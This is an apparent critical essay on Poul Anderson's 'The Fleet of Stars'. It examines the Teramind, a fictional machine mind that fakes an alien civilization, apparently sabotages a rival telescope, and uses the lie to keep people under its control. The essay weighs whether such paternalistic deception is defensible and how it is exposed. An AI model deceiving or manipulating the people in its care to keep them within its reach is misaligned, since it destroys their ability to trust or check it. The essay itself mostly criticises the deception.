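One possible answer, which the books support, is that she began as a human being. The blog post *Demeter Before The Colonists Arrive* (2018) describes how downloads prepared the first colony planet in chapter 48 of *Harvest of Stars*. Microscopic machines break rock into mineral grains, robots add synthetic humus, and the wind carries organic matter up the lower mountain slopes. Two of the downloads are recognisably people with jobs to do, despite their machine bodies. The download of Kyra Davis, the pilot who helped to save Fireball, has an aircraft for a body. She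 carries the download of the ecologist Gabriel Berecz, who has caterpillar treads, telescopic sensors and many arms.

A Life Mother of human origin might keep the attachment to other people that a "pure mind" of Chuan's kind could lack. But the altered Guthrie was also of human origin, as was Venator, who serves the cybercosm faithfully. And no one knows how human a mind would remain after centuries of running a planet. Kirkus Reviews calls the Life Mother of Amaterasu a "planetary consciousness", which sounds rather different from the Kyra Davis who flew an aircraft.

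A return to living flesh is a clearer difference. According to Poul Anderson Appreciation, the colonists of Amaterasu have living bodies, and by the end of the novel Guthrie and Fenn are both due to wake in new ones there. For them a machine is a way to cross space, and Fenn can feel the wind and hold a tiller again. But the Life Mother stays in her machine, and new arrivals depend on her for their bodies, more completely than any citizen of Earth depends on the cybercosm.

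The evidence of consent is weaker. Kirkus Reviews says that the colonists developed the Life Mother, so presumably the first of them wanted her. But people on Earth developed conscious machines too, and their descendants had to live with the result. To tell the cases apart, one would need to know whether later generations of colonists can overrule or replace her.

The scope of the Life Mother's authority may matter more. She guides the living environment, while the cybercosm manages politics, energy and exploration. Anderson thought some common control of the environment was legitimate even in a very free society. He told Poole and Scott it was like quarantine for an infectious disease, because everyone shares the same surroundings. But on a planet whose soil and air are still being made, environmental questions could extend to where people may build and how many children they may have, so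 even this narrow job could give her a great deal of power.

The start of the plot offers some evidence that the colonists are free to leave. Guthrie decides to send a copy of himself to the Solar System, and the Life Mother doesn't stop him, whereas the Teramind forbids ventures that would take people beyond its reach. Guthrie is the colonists' leader, so his case doesn't prove that anyone could go. But if ordinary colonists have the same freedom, they have what Anderson considered a basic right, which the people in the Teramind's care lack.

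### The different outcome in *Genesis*

In Anderson's *Genesis*, humanity finds no such way out. People cannot cross the distances between stars, and they die out on Earth. Machine minds spread through the galaxy, and Gaia, the one that looks after Earth, re-creates human beings. According to Publishers Weekly, the ageing Sun threatens Earth, and another machine mind, Wayfarer, must determine whether the planet should be saved. Wayfarer contains the consciousness of Christian Brannock, a man who went to the stars. He and Laurinda, a woman who stayed on Earth, meet and fall in love in virtual human form while exploring Gaia's simulated civilizations. Human personalities survive in both books, but in *The Fleet of Stars* they can also become flesh again on another planet. The independence that Guthrie and Fenn defend depends on that technology as well as on their courage.

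## The false discovery and what it shows

Chuan asks people to trust the Teramind, a mind they cannot understand. They also have to take the discovery it invents for them on trust, because hardly anyone can reach the place where they could check it.

### Why so few people can check

Light that grazes the edge of the Sun bends by an angle of 4GM/(c²R), where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, R its radius and c the speed of light. The angle is tiny, about 8.5 millionths of a radian. Rays grazing opposite edges of the Sun therefore meet a long way behind it, at a distance of R divided by the angle, or R²c²/4GM. For a radius of 696,000 kilometres, that is about 82 billion kilometres, 550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Light that passes farther from the Sun bends less and meets farther away, so nothing comes to a focus any closer. (This is ordinary physics, not a figure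 from the novel.)

Neptune, the outermost planet, is only 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. An observer also has to be on the opposite side of the Sun from the target. To turn the view by one degree, the instruments would have to move sideways by almost ten times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

People on Earth could hardly make such a trip without the cybercosm's help. The Proserpinans are better placed, since their asteroid is travelling outward from the Kuiper Belt, just beyond Neptune, toward the much more distant Oort Cloud. With their own lens, they could check whether a discovery was real or false.

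### From the rumour to the raids

The rumour that the Teramind has suppressed a spectacular discovery turns out to be wrong, because there was no such discovery. The other accusation, that it sabotaged the Proserpinans' own lens, is easy to believe. The cybercosm says it is still studying the observations, but the accusations are at least sixty years old when Guthrie arrives, because his voyage takes that long. That is a long time for a mind so far superior to a human one to study its results.

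The rumours add to the fighting on Mars. According to Publishers Weekly, the fighting ends in the deaths of two of the book's most likable characters. One is Kinna, who dies in chapter 25 in a gunfight that the blogger at Poul Anderson Appreciation compares to a Western.

In chapter 26, Chuan tells Fenn about the lens's supposed discovery, an ancient machine civilization far off in space. Anderson prepares for this scene by showing how badly Chuan copes with questions about the lens. When Kinna asks, she feels as if she has stabbed him. In chapter 20, he loses his usual calm and screams at Fenn that he will say no more. In the chapter 26 scene, he gets up, goes to the viewport and stands "staring out at the night" with his hands clasped behind his back. When Fenn turns to him eagerly, Chuan sees it from the corner of his eye and doesn't look back.

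The blogger, who was rereading the book and knew the ending, thinks Chuan does this because his eyes would give him away. A first-time reader could easily think he is sad because the discovery is real and he fears what it will do to people.

According to Kirkus Reviews (1997), Fenn successfully raids the Martian station that receives the lens's data, which seem to confirm that such civilizations exist. Guthrie doesn't believe it and organizes his own raid on the focus of the lens. The information he gets there shows conclusively that they don't exist. The Teramind made them up to control the people in its charge.

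### Where the accounts differ

It is unclear whether Fenn heard Chuan's story first and then went after the evidence, or took the data in his raid and then heard Chuan explain them. The blog places Chuan's telling Fenn about the civilization in chapter 26 and a description of the images in chapter 27, but it does not mention the raid, while Kirkus mentions the raid but not Chuan.

If Kirkus is right, the false evidence was already in the station's records when Fenn took it. This suggests that the secrecy was part of the deception, since people would be more inclined to believe in a marvel if they had to steal the evidence than if the cybercosm announced it. None of the reviewers says that the Teramind planned this, and the sabotage of the Proserpinans' lens would have made sense even without such a plan.

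The accounts of the ending are harder to reconcile. Hibbert places the supposed discovery at the center of the galaxy and says the heroes have to decide whether to publish the hidden observations without having time to examine them. Kirkus describes no such choice, and the blog says only that the series ends with the defeat of the machines' plot. Hibbert may have been avoiding a spoiler, since he never says that the discovery is false. Or the choice may come after the heroes get the data from the focus but before they study them.

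If Fenn had released the data he took from the Martian station, he would have spread the Teramind's lie, probably more convincingly than Chuan could. Freedom to publish would not have protected anyone from it. Someone also had to repeat the observation independently, and Guthrie needed a ship to do that.

### How the lie would keep people at home

According to the blogger, the machines intended the discovery to demoralize people and to keep them entranced by the false civilization for their whole lives instead of venturing beyond the cybercosm's control.

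The first effect depends on distance. The center of the galaxy is about 26,000 light-years away, so if Hibbert has the location right, nobody could go and look. People could study the civilization only through the lens, and the cybercosm could keep them interested indefinitely with new images. The second effect comes from what the civilization is. Ancient machines would suggest that minds like the Teramind inherit the universe everywhere, and that humans had arrived too late to matter much. This is a guess at the cybercosm's reasoning, but it would explain why it invented a civilization of machines rather than living creatures.

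In the same chapter, Chuan tells Fenn that the project to transform a Martian moon and terraform Mars "was always more an ideal...than a business venture", and compares it to the state of Israel and to the movement for a space program in the twentieth century. If enthusiasm is all that keeps such a project going, the cybercosm can stop it without forbidding it, just by giving the enthusiasts something more exciting to think about.

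The plan could also have backfired, because news of another civilization might make some people more eager to travel, even if they could only get a little closer to it. But at least one reader may have found the invention appealing. A Goodreads reviewer enjoyed the novel until the last few pages, where Anderson "destroys an element that I was actually really liking". The reviewer doesn't name the element, but the civilization is an obvious candidate.

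### Can a guardian deceive people for their own good?

A defender of the Teramind could say that the lie is kinder than the alternatives. A guardian that abhors violence and wants people to stay can forbid them to leave, wreck their equipment or give them a reason to lose interest, and the last of these hurts them least. Those who believed the story would have a great mystery to work on and would never learn that it was false. Human guardians sometimes lie to the people they look after, and we can still think them benevolent.

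The machines have lost interest in the external universe, according to Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Poul Anderson's Two AI Future Histories* (2017), so they might not even think that people were losing much. They might find an invented civilization more interesting to study than the real sky.

People who study the stars usually want to know what is there. The lie would do the most harm to the most curious, who would spend their careers studying it and learn nothing about the universe. They might be happy, but the Teramind would have made them fail at the thing they cared about.

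A well-meant lie is also easier to defend when the liar can admit it later. A doctor who hides bad news from a patient for a week can explain why afterwards, and the patient may agree that it was for the best. The Teramind could never explain, because its lie stops working as soon as people learn of it. Nicol learned of the Lunarians' trick in time to decide whether to help them anyway, but the people the Teramind deceives would never get that chance.

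If the cybercosm wants people to stay at home because free organic life threatens its plans for the distant future, the lie mainly benefits the machines. People may live pleasantly as a result, but the Teramind would have had the same reason to lie even if they did not.

The fighting on Mars makes the lie look worse. The Teramind may not have started the rumours, but it could have answered them at any time by letting people use the lens, since there was nothing there to hide. Instead it let the suspicion continue through nearly thirty years of violence. The guerrillas are responsible for their own attacks, and they might have found another cause. Still, a guardian whose main achievement is peace should have been willing to give up a secret to preserve it.

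The blogger considers the deception "immense and unforgivable" and thinks it alone invalidates Chuan's side of the argument. Chuan had listed unfree speech among the ancient horrors that the Synesis prevents. The blogger asks how people can speak freely if they can think only within falsehoods that someone else has planted and maintains. Fenn could say whatever he liked about the machine civilization without being punished, but everything he said would start from the Teramind's fabrication.

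This is a good answer to Chuan's claim about speech, but it doesn't refute his whole case. The machines have ended famine, and the lie doesn't change that. But the lie takes away people's reason to believe the cybercosm about anything they cannot check for themselves, including its claims that its restrictions are necessary.

### What becomes of Chuan's claim about truth

The lie does not strictly contradict Chuan's claim that the machine mind seeks truth, because a mind can want very much to know the truth and have no interest in sharing it. The Teramind presumably knows exactly what the lens has shown.

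The lie is harder to reconcile with the goodness that Chuan also claims for the machine. He told Fenn that the Teramind actually has what Plato, Jesus and the Buddha could only talk about, so he can't excuse the lie as a single lapse by a mind that sincerely values honesty. People often fall short in this way, and their ideals survive it. But if the Teramind also praises an ideal and fails to live up to it, it is in the same position as everyone else.

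Chuan could instead argue that deceiving people is good, all things considered. In that case the machine has not failed, but most of the people in its care would not recognize its kind of goodness, and invoking Jesus and the Buddha is no argument for it. Chuan himself does not seem at ease with it. He knows the machine mind from the inside, as few humans do, yet he cannot look at Fenn while lying on its behalf.

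### Would so superior a mind lie, and would it be caught?

The blogger thinks the deception makes the cybercosm "incredible" as well as wrong, because "We should expect truth, not lies, from a pure intellect." On this view, Anderson gave the machines a vice they would not have so that his heroes could win.

The best reply is that only Chuan describes the machines as pure in this sense, and that the lie is in character for the cybercosm of the earlier books. It hid Proserpina for centuries, and only practical objections kept it from seizing Lirion. A mind like this would tell the truth when the truth was useful. It wants people to stay, and its intellect makes it good at working out how to keep them.

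The blogger points out that Aycharaych, a character in Anderson's earlier novel *The Day of Their Return*, also lies about a cosmic civilization. Aycharaych is an enemy agent working against the people he deceives, whereas Chuan is supposed to be looking after the people he lies to.

It is harder to explain why the Teramind gets caught. If it overlooked anything, it was probably Guthrie, who comes from a society it does not govern and has no reason to trust its word or its records. Open Road Media, the publisher, suggests that the Teramind failed to account for the human desire to be free, but that can't be right, because the whole deception is an attempt to deal with that desire.

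Distance may have helped him as well. Light takes more than three days to travel from the inner Solar System to the nearest point of the focus. If the Teramind is near the planets it governs, it could not have directed the defence of its instruments against a raid, because the machines there would have had to wait about a week for an answer. This delay follows from the physics, but it is unclear whether Anderson uses it in the raid.

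The same physics creates a weakness in the plan that a mind hoping to fool humanity for many lifetimes should have foreseen. Every star bends light, and Alpha Centauri A, which is only a little larger and heavier than the Sun, would focus it at a distance from itself of less than 800 times that between the Earth and the Sun. The colonists there could build their own lens and point it at the supposed civilization, and the cybercosm could do nothing to stop them.

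Hibbert offers a partial answer when he says that the separated branches of humanity no longer have regular contact. The Teramind may have counted on the colonists never hearing of the discovery, or on nobody at home hearing what the colonists had found. But the Proserpinans' message to Alpha Centauri shows that this was risky. Anderson needed the Teramind to be a clever opponent that could still lose through carelessness, and he does not fully reconcile the two.

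### An honest Teramind

Liberty is easier to defend against the machine mind in *The Fleet of Stars* than against the opponent McGath saw in *The Stars Are Also Fire*, because a guardian at its best would not have invented the civilization. Anderson comes closest to showing an honest refusal when Venator openly refuses to give Lirion the antimatter, but even then Venator hides his real reason and denies that the cybercosm dominates the Federation.

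Suppose the Teramind had let everyone see through the lens, admitted that it had found nobody, and explained that it wanted people to stay because free organic life might endanger the machines' survival. Fenn would still want to run his own life, Nicol would still want something new to write about, and the Lunarians would still fear assimilation. Their reasons for leaving don't depend on the lie, and neither does the right to leave that Anderson defended in his own name. The truth might even encourage them to go, because if Fenn is right that only living things give the universe meaning, the absence of other civilizations gives life more reason to spread.

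They would probably have fewer allies. Many people who would be furious at a deception might listen to an honest request, especially from a guardian that had kept them fed and at peace. The Teramind could also argue that humans are not ready to swarm out into the universe. The blogger sees the question of whether they are ready, or ever will be, as the crux of this novel and of two others by Anderson, *Planet of No Return* and *The Avatar*. People have already lived around other stars for a thousand years, and their record is better evidence than a forecast, even one from an honest Teramind that might know more about this than any human.

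The Teramind would also find it hard to prove that it was honest. Nobody can follow its thinking, so people could only test its honesty by checking some of what it told them. Another post on *Genesis* at the blog Poul Anderson Appreciation makes the similar point that simulated people cannot scientifically analyze an intervention by the mind that contains them if they cannot repeat it. To check the Teramind's reports, people would need their own instruments at the focus and their own ships to get there. If the Teramind allowed them both, it would find it very difficult to keep them at home.
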